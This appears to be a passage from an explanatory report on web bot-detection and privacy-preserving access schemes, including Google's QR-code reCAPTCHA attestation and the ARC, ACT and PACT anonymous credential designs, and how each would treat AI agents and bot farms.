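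GrapheneOS mainly objected to Google extending phone attestation to every other kind of computer. Someone using Linux or Windows might need an iPhone or a Google-certified Android phone to open a website. *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (Doctorow, 2026) objected that companies could use the check to block people who had tried to avoid ads and trackers by choosing Android versions without Google's software. According to CyberInsider, the cloud storage company MEGA warned that Google might later remove the alternatives to scanning.

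Some of the criticism was about what the check might become. GrapheneOS acknowledged in May that the check still worked on GrapheneOS phones if their owners installed Play Services as an ordinary app without special privileges. Play Integrity rejects those phones, so the check probably didn't require a passing verdict then, but GrapheneOS expects Google to add that requirement later.

Google's response has been limited. CyberInsider reports that Google has presented the check as a fraud-prevention measure rather than a hardware attestation requirement. On its help page in July 2026, Google called the check "experimental" and told people who couldn't complete it to choose a visual or audio challenge. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR code as a preview feature from 24 July and, as of the latest entry on 25 August, show no general release.

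Google was also testing a check that didn't depend on an approved phone. Visitors would make a gesture, such as a wave, for their webcam, according to *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026). This tests more directly for a person, but visitors would have to give Google video of their hand.

### Why a site might want attestation anyway

Attestation makes an attacker pay for something that most honest visitors already own. A bot operator can create a thousand browser profiles for almost nothing, but a thousand approved phones are expensive. Language models can solve many of the puzzles that used to stop bots, but that ability doesn't help a bot that needs an approved phone and doesn't have one. Attestation is also easy for most people, who only have to scan a code or, with Private Access Tokens, do nothing.

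Requiring an approved device could also reduce tracking. Wiser hoped sites would stop fingerprinting visitors once they had a more reliable signal, and gave the example of people losing concert tickets to many fake buyers. A signed statement that a device is genuine would reveal far less than a login on every page, if that were the alternative.

As with farmed Private Access Tokens, the cost to an attacker depends on the price of a phone and how often it can pass a check. Kushnir (2026), writing for a rival CAPTCHA vendor, estimates that a bot farm can buy suitable Android phones for about $30 each and point their cameras at screens. A thousand phones would cost $30,000. If each passed 20 checks a day, the farm could pass 7.3 million in a year. Before labour and electricity, that is about 0.4 cents per check, which a ticket reseller could easily afford.

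Google could make farming harder by looking for phones that pass too many checks. A commenter in the Google broke reCAPTCHA thread expects private farms to be short-lived because Google can log the checks and look for patterns. But ordinary logs that expose a farm can also link an honest person's visits. The same commenter warns that the new reCAPTCHA could let Google connect someone's accounts on unrelated services. According to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026), the websites using reCAPTCHA, not Google, now decide how to use visitors' data. This restricts what Google may do with the data but doesn't make the visits technically impossible to link.

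Attestation is weaker evidence about AI agents. If the site flags Ana's agent while the agent is buying a ticket on her laptop, she can scan the code with her phone and let it continue. The site learns that someone with a suitable phone approved the session, but not who is using the browser. That may be enough for a ticket seller, because Ana has taken responsibility for the purchase, but not for an advertiser who wants a person to see the page. An agent that controlled the phone might be able to approve the session without her.

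The check also burdens people who delegate tasks so they don't have to be present. An agent that tries to book a campsite for Ana when reservations open at 3 a.m. will get stuck if she is asleep. A farm that keeps phones pointed at its screens could pass the check at any hour.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

Many people lack a suitable phone for reasons unrelated to abuse. Some own only a basic phone, some have a device too old for the required software, and others have removed Google's software on purpose. Fraud Defense also lets site owners set rules based on a visitor's IP address, network or browser name, so a rule aimed at a VPN's network would apply to all its customers. Someone who uses a VPN and a phone without Google's software could therefore be more likely to see the QR code and less able to pass.

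These visitors can still use the visual and audio challenges, so they face extra work but are not completely blocked. Removing those challenges would have much more serious consequences because so many websites use Google's services.

Google also decides which Android phones to certify. GrapheneOS says certified manufacturers must include Chrome, so a reCAPTCHA rule that favoured certified phones would strengthen Google's browser as well. EFF argues that a dominant company can use technical restrictions like this to keep competitors out, and notes that Google has lost three federal antitrust cases. Neither source shows that Google designed the QR check to exclude competitors, but a competing operating system would still need Google's approval to give its users the same access.

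A different attester wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. GrapheneOS also opposes Unified Attestation, a system backed by several European companies, because it would still let a central group decide which devices and software people could use.

### Could someone still build their own browser?

In April 2026, Cloudflare proposed judging new ways of controlling access to the web by whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access. It wrote that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers became the only signal that worked.

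A site will accept a hardware attestation from a home-built device only if it trusts the key that signed the attestation. Whether a design meets Cloudflare's test therefore depends mostly on what happens to visitors who can't provide an accepted attestation.

| Design | What happens to someone with a home-built device and browser? | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity or App Attest as a condition of entry | They can't get in | No |
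| WEI without a holdback | Each site decides whether to admit them | Only if sites don't require tokens |
| WEI with a holdback | They look like people whose tokens the system withheld | Yes, if sites tolerate missing tokens |
| Private Access Tokens | They get the site's usual checks | Yes, while those checks remain usable |
| reCAPTCHA's QR code | They need a supported phone or must choose another challenge | Yes, while the alternatives remain usable |
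| Direct hardware attestation with a list of trusted keys | They must persuade each site to trust their key | Not if the site requires it |

The designs that meet the test do so by letting people in without attestation, which limits how well they can stop bots. An AI agent that can't scan a QR code can choose the visual challenge instead, and attackers would have little reason to buy phones if the puzzles were cheaper to solve. Making the puzzles much harder would stop more bots, but also more people without approved phones.

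Attestation can therefore safely offer some visitors a shortcut, but it can't both be an effective barrier and leave the web open unless the other ways in are also hard to abuse. Mozilla argues that Private Access Tokens can't simply accept other kinds of proof, because an open system would let anyone act as attester and issuer, and those two roles must not collude. If sites came to depend on these tokens, people would need expensive hardware from a small group of manufacturers to use the web.

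## Can a website limit anonymous visitors without asking whether they are human?

A website can cap each visitor's requests without learning their identity or whether they are human, as long as nobody can easily collect thousands of credentials. Two designs, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), use cryptography to do this without letting the site link one request to another. The IETF stopped work on ARC in July 2026 because a future quantum computer could break its privacy protections. ACT doesn't have that flaw, but it is still a draft. Request caps also do little against harms that take only a few requests.

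### The case against the human-or-bot question

In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that knowing whether a visitor is human doesn't solve most of a site's problems, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". Traffic can look automated when a chief executive's browser summarises the news, a fan's software books concert tickets when sales open at night, or a company routes its employees' traffic through a proxy. Cloudflare would rather sites ask whether the traffic is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify the load it creates, and whether someone is gaming the ads.

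Cloudflare's argument is about intent and behaviour, whereas Mozilla's case for capping requests is only about volume.

In an example from Cloudflare, a server can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200, so without more information it has to drop half of them at random. Suppose 20 people send one request each and a scraper sends the other 180. Random dropping would turn away about ten of the people. A cap of five requests a second per visitor would admit all 20 people and five of the scraper's requests, and it would work just as well if some of the 20 were agents.

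To limit each anonymous visitor, a site has to decide which requests come from the same one. Sites mostly use IP addresses, cookies and fingerprints, which are also used for tracking. Cloud agents make these identifiers even less useful. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that customers of one agent platform share a small range of addresses and identical software. If one customer attacks a site, the site may have to block the whole platform, including people who only want to order a pizza. The platform could identify the customer behind each request, but Cloudflare considers that an unacceptable privacy risk. It suggests instead that the platform vouch for its customers to an issuer of anonymous credentials. A platform that vouched for too many customers would risk losing the issuer's trust.

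### What a cap can't stop

Some abuse needs only one request per visitor. A fake view of an advertisement wastes the advertiser's money even if the software behind it never returns. If a restaurant has 40 reviews averaging four stars, ten one-star reviews from ten accounts will lower its rating to 3.4. Someone who impersonates a bank may need to send only one message. One visit is enough to copy an article, and Cloudflare points out that a publisher can't tell whether a page it sends out will be used for one person's private summary or to train a model for a million users.

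Patient attackers can also stay under a cap by using many credentials. An attacker with 10,000 credentials can try ten passwords a day with each, making 100,000 attempts a day while staying far below a limit of 100 per credential. A bank can count wrong passwords for each account without knowing anything about the visitors, but that won't help if the attacker tries one common password on each of 100,000 accounts.

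Unlinkability makes this harder to detect, because it hides the connection between the attacker's requests just as it hides the connection between Ana's. The cap is therefore only as strong as the check a visitor must pass to get a credential. If the site lowered the cap from 100 attempts a day to ten, an attacker would need ten times as many credentials to make the same number of attempts, but the lower cap would also restrict people who use the site heavily.

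### Can a system be decentralised, anonymous and accountable?

Cloudflare claims that any way of governing access to websites can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable.

| Pair | Cloudflare's example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can return as someone new |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | Visitors reveal their activity to another company |
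| Anonymous and accountable | Nothing in wide use | Someone has to set and enforce rules |

For the last pair, the closest precedent Cloudflare can find is the system of website security certificates, whose rules hold servers accountable but not visitors.

This describes existing tools, and Cloudflare doesn't define the three terms precisely or offer a proof. Cloudflare ends the same post by proposing to build something private, open and accountable. It calls decentralisation mandatory for the open web but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve it.

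If anyone can get a new identity for free, and nobody can connect it with the old one, bans and caps have no force. A decentralised system can prevent this by having each issuer require something scarce, such as a paid account. If ten independent issuers each allowed 100 requests a day, someone who qualified with all ten could make 1,000. A site that trusted only three of the issuers would reduce that to 300. Trusting more issuers therefore loosens the cap but doesn't remove it.

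Holding visitors accountable could mean capping their use of the site, withdrawing their access after they misbehave, or naming and punishing them. ARC enforces a cap while keeping visitors anonymous, and ACT can also withdraw access. Neither can be used to name an abuser, because neither has a way to remove anonymity.

### How ARC counts requests

Single-use tokens can already enforce a cap, since an issuer can limit each user to, for example, 100 an hour. But a browser can't safely show the same token to two sites, because the sites could use it to link the visits. A separate cap for each site therefore requires a separate batch of tokens. ARC replaces the batches with one credential, from which the browser can derive a fixed number of one-time proofs for each site that accepts it.

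Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe three steps:

1. **Issuance.** Ana's browser picks a random secret and sends it to the issuer in masked form. The issuer certifies the secret without seeing it, and proves that it used its published key. This makes it hard for the issuer to mark Ana by using a special key for her.
2. **Request.** The browser keeps a counter that starts at zero. For each request, it combines the secret and the counter into a *tag*. It sends the tag with a freshly disguised copy of the credential and a proof that everything fits together.
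3. **Check.** The site verifies the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If the tag is new, the site stores it and admits the request.

The tag is one divided by the sum of the secret and the counter. A toy version uses only the remainders after dividing by 11. In this version, 1/4 is 3 because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. Ana's secret is 4, and the limit is three requests.

| Counter | Secret plus counter | Tag | Why |
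|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 = 11 + 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 = 44 + 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 = 11 + 1 |

For a fourth request, a counter of 3 would give a new tag, 8, but the browser couldn't prove that 3 is within the limit. It would have to reuse 0, 1 or 2, which would repeat a tag the site has already stored.

The browser proves that its counter is within the limit without revealing it. For a limit of three, it commits to two hidden digits, proves that each is either 0 or 1, and proves that they add up to the counter. Two digits can only add up to 0, 1 or 2. For a limit of 1,000, it uses ten digits with values of 488, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, which add up to at most 999.

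Early versions of ARC showed the counter to the site. If only one visitor had made more than 900 requests, the site could link counters of 901 and 902 to the same person. In a September 2025 message quoted in the mailing-list thread *Call for adoption*, ARC's developers said they were adding a way to hide the counter.

### What hides the secret

The toy tags hide nothing, because anyone who sees a tag of 3 can work out that 1/3 is 4. Real ARC adds a step that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The browser and the site compute a starting number from public information, such as the site's name and the date. The browser then combines that number with the value from the table and sends the site only the result.

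In a slightly larger toy example, the starting number is 13 for a ticket seller and 6 for a newspaper. Ana's browser raises that number to the power 3, 9 or 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Site | Counter 0 | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | 13^3 → 12 | 13^9 → 3 | 13^2 → 8 |
| Newspaper | 6^3 → 9 | 6^9 → 16 | 6^2 → 13 |

Ana gets three requests at each site, and the two sets of tags share no numbers. To recover her secret, the ticket seller would have to find which power of 13 gives 12, which is an example of the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy here because there are only 11 powers to try, but ARC uses an elliptic curve with about 2^256 possibilities, far too many for any ordinary computer.

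Ana's requests are hidden only among requests that use the same issuer's key and the same public information. If a small site received 240 ARC requests a day and included the hour as well as the date in that information, the average group would contain only ten requests. Her browser also has to remember its counter. If she restored her laptop from yesterday's backup, the counter could return to an earlier value and cause the browser to repeat a tag. The site would then refuse the request, and the repeated tag would link it to the earlier one.

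### Why the IETF dropped ARC

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. In *Late binding with PQ privacy*, Patton (2026) showed the IETF's Privacy Pass group how an attacker could use one to link ARC requests. In the toy example, the attacker would turn the ticket seller's tags back into 3, 9 and 2, then into 4, 5 and 6. These are consecutive, so they probably came from one credential. The newspaper's tags would also give 4, 5 and 6, which links Ana's visits to both sites. Real secrets are so large that two people's numbers would almost never be this close by chance.

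The attack matters before such a computer exists, because sites have to store tags to spot repeats, and someone could analyse them later. Patton thinks quantum computers may arrive as early as 2029. They could also forge today's single-use tokens, but issuers can respond to forgery by changing systems then, whereas nobody can make an exposed browsing history private again. Patton therefore argued that any new scheme should at least prevent an attacker with a quantum computer from linking visits.

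Patton also presented a possible replacement for the tag, designed by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. The browser commits to a secret random curve and uses points on it as tags. One point on a straight line isn't enough to work out where the line goes, but two points are. With a more complicated curve, the browser can reveal a fixed number of points without revealing any others, however powerful the observer's computer. But the work grows in proportion to the limit, so a limit of 1,000 would take a lot of work. The limit also applies to requests to all sites combined. Nobody had completed a full security analysis of the design.

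An IETF group adopted ARC in October 2025 on the condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the group finished its work, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) records that the group dropped ARC on 22 July 2026 because it couldn't find an "attractive version" that a quantum computer couldn't link. The draft expired on 3 September.

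### How ACT keeps a hidden balance

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a system, ACT, that gives each visitor a balance of credits. The visitor holds a credential that contains the balance and a random serial number called a *nullifier*. The visitor can use each credential only once, but gets a new one in return with the remaining balance.

Suppose a ticket seller issues Ana a credential holding ten credits. The seller deducts three credits for a search and returns one if the search turns out to be easy to run.

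1. Ana's browser reveals the nullifier and offers three credits. It also sends a masked version of the remaining seven and of a new nullifier, with a proof that the credential is valid and that the remainder isn't negative.
2. The seller checks that nobody has used the nullifier before, then records it.
3. The seller runs the search and decides to return one credit. It adds one to the masked seven without unmasking it, signs the result and sends it back.
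4. The browser turns the reply into a new credential worth 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 credits.

| | Ana's browser | The ticket seller |
|---|---|---|
| Old balance | 10 | Hidden |
| Credits offered | 3 | 3 |
| Credits returned | 1 | 1 |
| New balance | 8 | Hidden |
| Old nullifier | Known | Known |
| New nullifier | Known | Hidden until the next purchase |

When Ana comes back, the seller receives a nullifier it hasn't seen before and can't connect it with the masked number it signed earlier. It also can't tell whether Ana or her agent ran the search. Both draw on the same eight credits if they share a credential.

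A site can't cancel single-use tokens, but ACT lets it respond to a visitor's behavior by refusing to send back a new credential, and the visitor then loses the whole remaining balance. *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* (Schlesinger), a November 2025 presentation, lists this as one of the main reasons for choosing ACT over ARC. But a site whose detector mistakes a privacy browser for a bot could confiscate that person's credits, and an anonymous visitor would have difficulty appealing.

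Another reason, according to the same presentation, is that a visitor can use a credential for only one request at a time. This prevents a bot from using its whole allowance at once, but it also slows down honest visitors. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, nobody can make more than ten requests a second. A browser may load dozens of images and scripts for one page, so a site would probably have to count each page or session toward the limit, rather than each file.

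### How ACT could still leak or fail

As with blind signatures, someone with a quantum computer could forge ACT credits but couldn't trace past visits. Schlesinger and Katz base the protection against forgery on two standard assumptions, that a certain elliptic-curve problem is hard to solve and that the hash function behaves as if it were perfectly random. Patton notes that cryptographers need to reconcile differences between the security analyses of ARC and ACT before they choose parameters.

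Other parts of the exchange can still identify people:

- Every credential contains a value called the context, which the site sees and which passes unchanged to each new credential. If an issuer gave Ana a context of her own, it could follow all her spending. Schlesinger and Katz say that issuers must give many users the same context if they want full unlinkability, so a careful browser would need some way to check this.
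- The site sees how much a visitor spends. That reveals nothing if every search costs three credits, but an unusual amount could identify a returning visitor.
- IP addresses and timing can link requests, as they can with any token.

Credits are also easy to pass on. A user can spend zero credits to get a new credential with the same balance and a fresh nullifier, which Schlesinger and Katz describe as a safe way to transfer credits to someone else. The same method would make resale safe. A scraper could buy unused credits from many people, and the site couldn't tell the resold credits from any others.

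Visitors can also lose credits by accident. Once the site has recorded a nullifier, the old credential no longer works, so a visitor whose connection drops before the new credential arrives loses the whole balance. The draft therefore requires issuers to let visitors retrieve a lost reply and browsers to save their secrets before spending any credits.

ACT has some support from large companies. Schlesinger, who works at Google, said in November 2025 that Chrome and Firefox were exploring how to use such technology on the web, and that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it for limiting AI agents. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Meunier, 2026) sets out how ACT would fit into Privacy Pass. In February 2026, both documents were individual proposals due to expire on 17 August, and the Privacy Pass group had not adopted either as an official project.

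### What the credentials cost

Cloudflare measured both schemes in October 2025 and compared them with two kinds of single-use token, blind RSA and VOPRF. Apple's system uses blind RSA tokens. Early versions of Privacy Pass used VOPRF tokens, which are smaller and faster, but only someone with the issuer's secret key can check them. The table adds up Cloudflare's figures for issuing and using enough tokens or credentials for 1,000 requests.

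| For 1,000 requests | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC (2025 version) | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 812 KB | 160 KB | 289 KB | 2,008 KB |
| Computing time, issuer and site | 2.73 s | 0.16 s | 0.74 s | 1.79 s |
| Computing time, visitor | 0.10 s | 0.23 s | 0.74 s | 2.25 s |
| Can the site cancel what is left? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Could a quantum computer link past visits? | No | No | Yes | No |

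Anonymous credentials save work mainly at issuance. An issuer needs 1.35 milliseconds to create one ARC credential good for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 VOPRF tokens. But the proofs sent with each request are larger and slower to check, which adds more work than issuance saves. Cloudflare concluded that servers currently do less work with single-use tokens than with anonymous credentials. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens but not for blind RSA tokens, which take longer to sign than either kind of credential takes to check.

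ARC later lost its size advantage too. In the version Cloudflare measured, which didn't yet hide the counter, each request carried 288 bytes. By the formula in the February 2026 draft by Yun and colleagues, each request carries 1,647 bytes when the limit is 1,000. A thousand requests then total about 1.6 megabytes, ten times as much as VOPRF tokens.

This overhead is small for an honest visitor. One ACT request takes about two milliseconds of computing on Ana's laptop and sends less data than a typical image. The overhead matters more to a site under attack, which has to check every proof before it can reject the bad ones. Each check takes 1.785 milliseconds, so a server that checks one proof at a time can handle about 560 a second, compared with about 27,000 blind RSA tokens.

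Anonymous credentials are therefore worth using for their features rather than their efficiency. ARC can set a separate limit for each site, and ACT can change a visitor's allowance in response to their behaviour. Cloudflare expected agents to need both. It suggested adding revocation to ARC by requiring a single-use token with every request and issuing the next token only if the visitor behaved, but visitors could then no longer make many requests at once. Patton suggested adding per-site limits to ACT, using a curve-based tag to start a separate balance at each site.

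The 2025 designs of ARC and ACT also restrict who can accept a credential, because checking a proof requires the issuer's secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on sites that use Cloudflare. Schlesinger and Katz's working draft of 16 February 2026 adds a version of ACT whose proofs anyone can check, using a kind of elliptic-curve cryptography that needs more computation. A site could then accept credits from a company without sharing the company's keys or routing traffic through its network.

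## Would Private Access Control Tokens keep the web open to any browser or agent?

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would admit people with any browser, and their AI agents, if a company the website trusts vouches for them. The company could be a VPN provider, a shop or an email service, and the website wouldn't learn which. PACT could also cap an agent's requests without anyone having to detect the agent. But websites could choose to trust only a few large companies. In August 2026, PACT was an unfinished set of drafts.

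### From Private State Tokens to PACT

Chromium's *Private State Token API* describes a system, formerly called Trust Tokens, that Chrome's engineers had already developed to let one site vouch for a visitor to another. A site that trusts a visitor gives their browser tokens that other sites can check later. Other browsers didn't adopt the system. W3C TAG's *Private Proof API*, a record of a discussion at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, helps explain why. One reviewer pointed out that a single bit from such a token could mean anything, such as that the visitor lives in a certain place, without the user knowing what it meant. The reviewers were discussing a narrower idea, in which a site could learn only whether it or another site had seen the browser before a certain time.

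PACT began as a proposal by Mozilla's Dennis Jackson, which Trouton (2025) put before the W3C's anti-fraud group in December 2025. Engineers worked out a design at a workshop in London the following May. Schlesinger (2026) reported that the participants' highest priority was to let sites reuse checks a visitor had already passed elsewhere. The participants counted AI agents in browsers as "user agents", the usual technical term for browsers, so agents would benefit too. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced the project together with Firefox, Chrome, Edge and the shopping platform Shopify, and committed to submitting it for standardisation.

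The design reached the IETF on 6 July under a new name, Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the roles and privacy goals. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the messages, with many details still marked "TODO". The IETF set up a mailing list for the work but no working group. In late August, both documents were still individual proposals, due to expire on 7 January 2027.

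Apple isn't among the partners Cloudflare named, and doesn't appear to have taken a public position. Its support would matter because it has required iPhone browsers to use its own engine. Chrome's engineers are also working on a smaller project, Private Verification Tokens, which Schlesinger (2026) described as using Privacy Pass tokens to spare people extra checks in private windows.

### How a VPN company could vouch for Ana

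Suppose Ana pays for a VPN and wants to buy a concert ticket. Thousands of other VPN customers share her IP address, so the ticket seller can't use it to set a fair limit for her. With PACT, her VPN company could act as an *anchor*, a party that vouches for people it already knows.

1. **Endorsement.** Ana logs in to the VPN company's website. Her browser picks a random serial number, and the company signs it without seeing it. The result is an *endorsement*. The company might give each subscriber ten a month.
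2. **Exchange.** Ana opens the ticket site. Its *moderator*, the party that sets its limits and often the site itself, sends a list of anchors it trusts. Her browser proves that it has an endorsement from one of them and gets a *credential* with a hidden balance of, say, 50 requests. The moderator records the serial number so that nobody can use the endorsement there again.
3. **Use.** The browser shows the credential when the site asks for it. The moderator learns whether the balance is high enough and sends back a new credential with an adjusted balance. If Ana browses normally, it might add another 50 requests. If her browser starts flooding the site, the moderator can subtract some or send nothing back.

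Ana would only have to log in to her VPN account as usual. The hidden balance would normally be an Anonymous Credit Token, but Schlesinger and colleagues also list two options built from ordinary Privacy Pass tokens. One is a single token that the moderator replaces after each visit. The other represents the balance with tokens worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a balance of 13 would be an 8, a 4 and a 1.

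Several sites can share a moderator. If the ticket seller and a newspaper shared one, Ana could use the same credential at both, and good behaviour at one would improve her access to the other, while bad behaviour would reduce her access to both. Mozilla would let each site use only one moderator, because a site that could ask for credentials from many moderators could use the answers as a fingerprint.

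The timing problem with Private Access Tokens could return if Ana's browser requested an endorsement only when the ticket seller asked for one, because the VPN company and the moderator could then match the times. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore discourage fetching endorsements on demand. They also warn that exchanging an endorsement and immediately using the new credential delays the browser's response, which could reveal that the two steps are linked. A browser can avoid this by waiting before it uses a new credential.

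### Hiding who vouched for her

If the moderator could see where Ana's endorsement came from, it would learn that she used a particular VPN. An endorsement from a clinic or a dating site would reveal something more sensitive. PACT therefore hides the anchor's identity, a technique Mozilla calls *issuer blinding*. Ana's browser proves that one of the anchors on the moderator's list signed her endorsement, but doesn't reveal which one.

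Schlesinger and colleagues plan to use an OR proof for this. They haven't finished the document that specifies the cryptography, but OR proofs usually build on a simpler proof for a single signer. In that proof, the browser commits to an opening number, receives a random challenge and calculates an answer. A browser with a valid endorsement can answer any challenge, but a browser without one can only produce a convincing answer by choosing the challenge first and working backwards to an opening number that fits.

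Suppose the moderator trusts Ana's VPN company, a bank and a shop. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, the proof works like this:

1. For the bank and the shop, the browser chooses the challenges 4 and 9 and builds fake proofs around them. For the VPN company, it prepares a genuine opening number.
2. It hashes all three opening numbers together with the moderator's request, and gets 7. The three challenges have to add up to this number.
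3. The VPN company's challenge must therefore be 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. The browser couldn't have known this in advance, so it needs Ana's endorsement to calculate the answer.

The moderator checks the three answers and the sum. It can then tell that at least one proof is genuine, but can't tell which one, because all three look equally valid. A browser with no endorsement would have to fake all three, and the sum would leave it with a challenge it couldn't answer. In this simple version, the proof gets longer with every anchor on the list. Mozilla says general-purpose methods for such proofs are often slow, but methods designed for a particular kind of signature can be much faster.

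Issuer blinding works only if the moderator's list of anchors is honest and varied. With only one anchor on the list, it hides nothing. A dishonest moderator could get the same result by listing one real anchor and nine invented ones, since every endorsement would have to come from the real one. Browsers would need a way to detect this, which is one of the details Schlesinger and colleagues have yet to settle. Even a list of real anchors can reveal something about visitors if the anchors have too much in common. If they were all banks in Portugal, the moderator would learn that a visitor probably lived there, which is a milder form of the objection to Private State Tokens.

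A moderator could also misuse the hidden balance to recognise people. Suppose it gives Ana's credential a balance of 137 and everyone else a different number. If it repeatedly checks that the balance is above zero and subtracts one, Ana will pass 137 times and then fail, which identifies her. If the moderator can choose any threshold for each check, it needs only ten yes-or-no answers to distinguish 1,024 people. Browsers therefore have to limit how many checks they answer during one visit, including when the visitor follows links to other sites.

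### Why the weakest anchor sets the starting limit

Because the moderator can't see which anchor vouched for Ana, it has to give everyone the same starting balance. If bank customers got more requests than VPN subscribers, the balance would reveal which anchor each person had used. Mozilla says moderators would in practice have to set the starting balance to suit the weakest anchor they trust.

Suppose a moderator wants each abusive request to cost an attacker at least one cent. If an endorsement from a VPN company costs the attacker 50 cents, it can come with 50 requests. But if the list also includes a free email service whose endorsements cost the attacker five cents, the limit has to be five requests for everyone, including Ana, because otherwise the attacker would use the email service.

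The moderator can raise a visitor's limit once she has used the site normally for a while. The low starting balance is therefore a temporary problem for regular visitors, but someone who visits only once is still held to it. Moderators also have a reason to remove weak anchors from their lists, because every visitor would then get a higher starting limit.

### How to find a bad anchor without identifying its users

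A careless anchor might endorse thousands of bots, and issuer blinding would prevent the moderator from seeing which anchor had endorsed them. Mozilla proposes that browsers report which anchor they used in an encrypted form that reveals only totals. It points to Prio, a system that splits each report between servers run by separate organisations.

Ana's report would be 1 for her VPN company, 0 for the bank and 0 for the shop. Her browser disguises these numbers by splitting each one into two random-looking parts, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits:

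| | VPN company | Bank | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the first server | 37 | 82 | 5 |
| Sent to the second server | 64 | 18 | 95 |
| Sum, last two digits | 01 | 00 | 00 |

Neither server can read Ana's report from its part alone. Each adds up the parts it receives from thousands of visitors, using larger numbers so that the totals fit, and the two servers combine only their totals. Suppose 4,000 credentials came from the VPN company, 3,500 from the bank and 2,500 from the shop. A second count, of credentials the moderator cancelled for abuse, gives 40, 35 and 425. The abuse rate is then 1% for the VPN company and the bank but 17% for the shop, so the moderator can stop trusting the shop without learning which visitors it endorsed.

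This would work only if browsers reported honestly. A bot operator could otherwise blame an innocent anchor, so the report would need a secure link to the endorsement. Schlesinger and colleagues have not yet designed one, and their section on feedback about anchors contains only a note to discuss Prio.

The moderator's mistakes would also distort the scores. If its detector often wrongly flagged VPN users or hardened browsers as bots, Ana's VPN company would look like a bad anchor even if all its subscribers were honest. Moderators could then drop the anchors that matter most to people who protect their privacy.

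### Two routes for AI agents

An agent can use Ana's own credential or get one through its operator.

Ana and her agent share the balance on her credential. Suppose she has 50 requests, uses ten to compare seats and has her agent use 25 to watch for returned tickets. If a fault then makes the agent reload the page 500 times, only the first 15 reloads will succeed. The moderator doesn't need to know which requests came from the agent, because the limit would work the same way if Ana had made them all. Schlesinger and colleagues say that the credential alone doesn't let the moderator or the site tell an agent's requests from its user's.

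PACT can therefore limit agents without flagging them. Manic (2026) argues in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT makes websites separate the question of whether a visitor is a person from the question of whether an agent is allowed. A site that only needs to limit requests wouldn't have to answer either question. But it could still recognise many agents by their typing or mouse movements, and a site that sells advertising would have a reason to.

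This arrangement also makes Ana responsible for what her agent does. If the agent breaks the site's rules, the moderator can reduce her balance, and she may lose access to every site that uses the same moderator. She could reduce this risk by exchanging a second endorsement for a separate credential and giving it to the agent. A cloud agent would need to keep the credential on its operator's servers, so she would also have to trust the operator not to use it for anyone else.

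The second route makes the agent's operator an anchor. The operator would endorse each customer's agent, much as a VPN company would endorse its subscribers. If one customer used an agent to attack a site, the moderator could cancel that agent's credential without blocking the whole platform. A site that didn't want the operator's agents could leave the operator off its list of anchors. The same method could work for crawlers that don't act for a particular person.

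What the site learns depends on how its moderator groups anchors:

| How the agent gets in | Does the credential reveal an agent? | What happens after abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| With Ana's credential | No | Ana's balance falls |
| Through its operator, on the same list as anchors for people | No | The agent loses its balance and the operator's score may fall |
| Through its operator, on a separate list for agents | Yes | The agent loses its balance and the operator's score may fall |

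A separate list would let a site set different rules for agents without fingerprinting anyone, but it would also be an "I am an agent" label, which takes away much of users' anonymity while agents are rare. The label would also be voluntary in practice, because local agents could use their owners' credentials if sites treated agents on the separate list worse.

### Could attackers collect endorsements?

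Attackers could buy accounts from anchors or take over other people's. Schlesinger and colleagues measure the damage as X × E requests, where X is the number of requests an attacker can make before the moderator cancels a credential and E is the number of endorsements the attacker has.

Suppose a VPN subscription costs $5 a month and comes with ten endorsements, and each credential allows 50 abusive requests before the moderator cancels it. One subscription then allows 500 abusive requests. Testing ten million stolen passwords would take 20,000 subscriptions and cost $100,000. A ticket reseller buying 1,000 tickets, at ten requests per ticket, would need only 20 subscriptions, which cost $100. As with device attestation, the cost deters bulk abuse much more than it deters a small number of profitable purchases.

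Schlesinger and colleagues want anchors to limit how many endorsements they give each person, and moderators to choose anchors that cover most honest visitors while keeping each person's total low. This will be difficult if every site is its own moderator, because Ana needs one endorsement for each new moderator and would need 40 to visit 40 new sites. An attacker with 40 endorsements could use them all at one site and make 2,000 requests. Each moderator also checks only its own records, so a dishonest browser could apparently use the same endorsement at several moderators, although an honest browser would discard it after one use.

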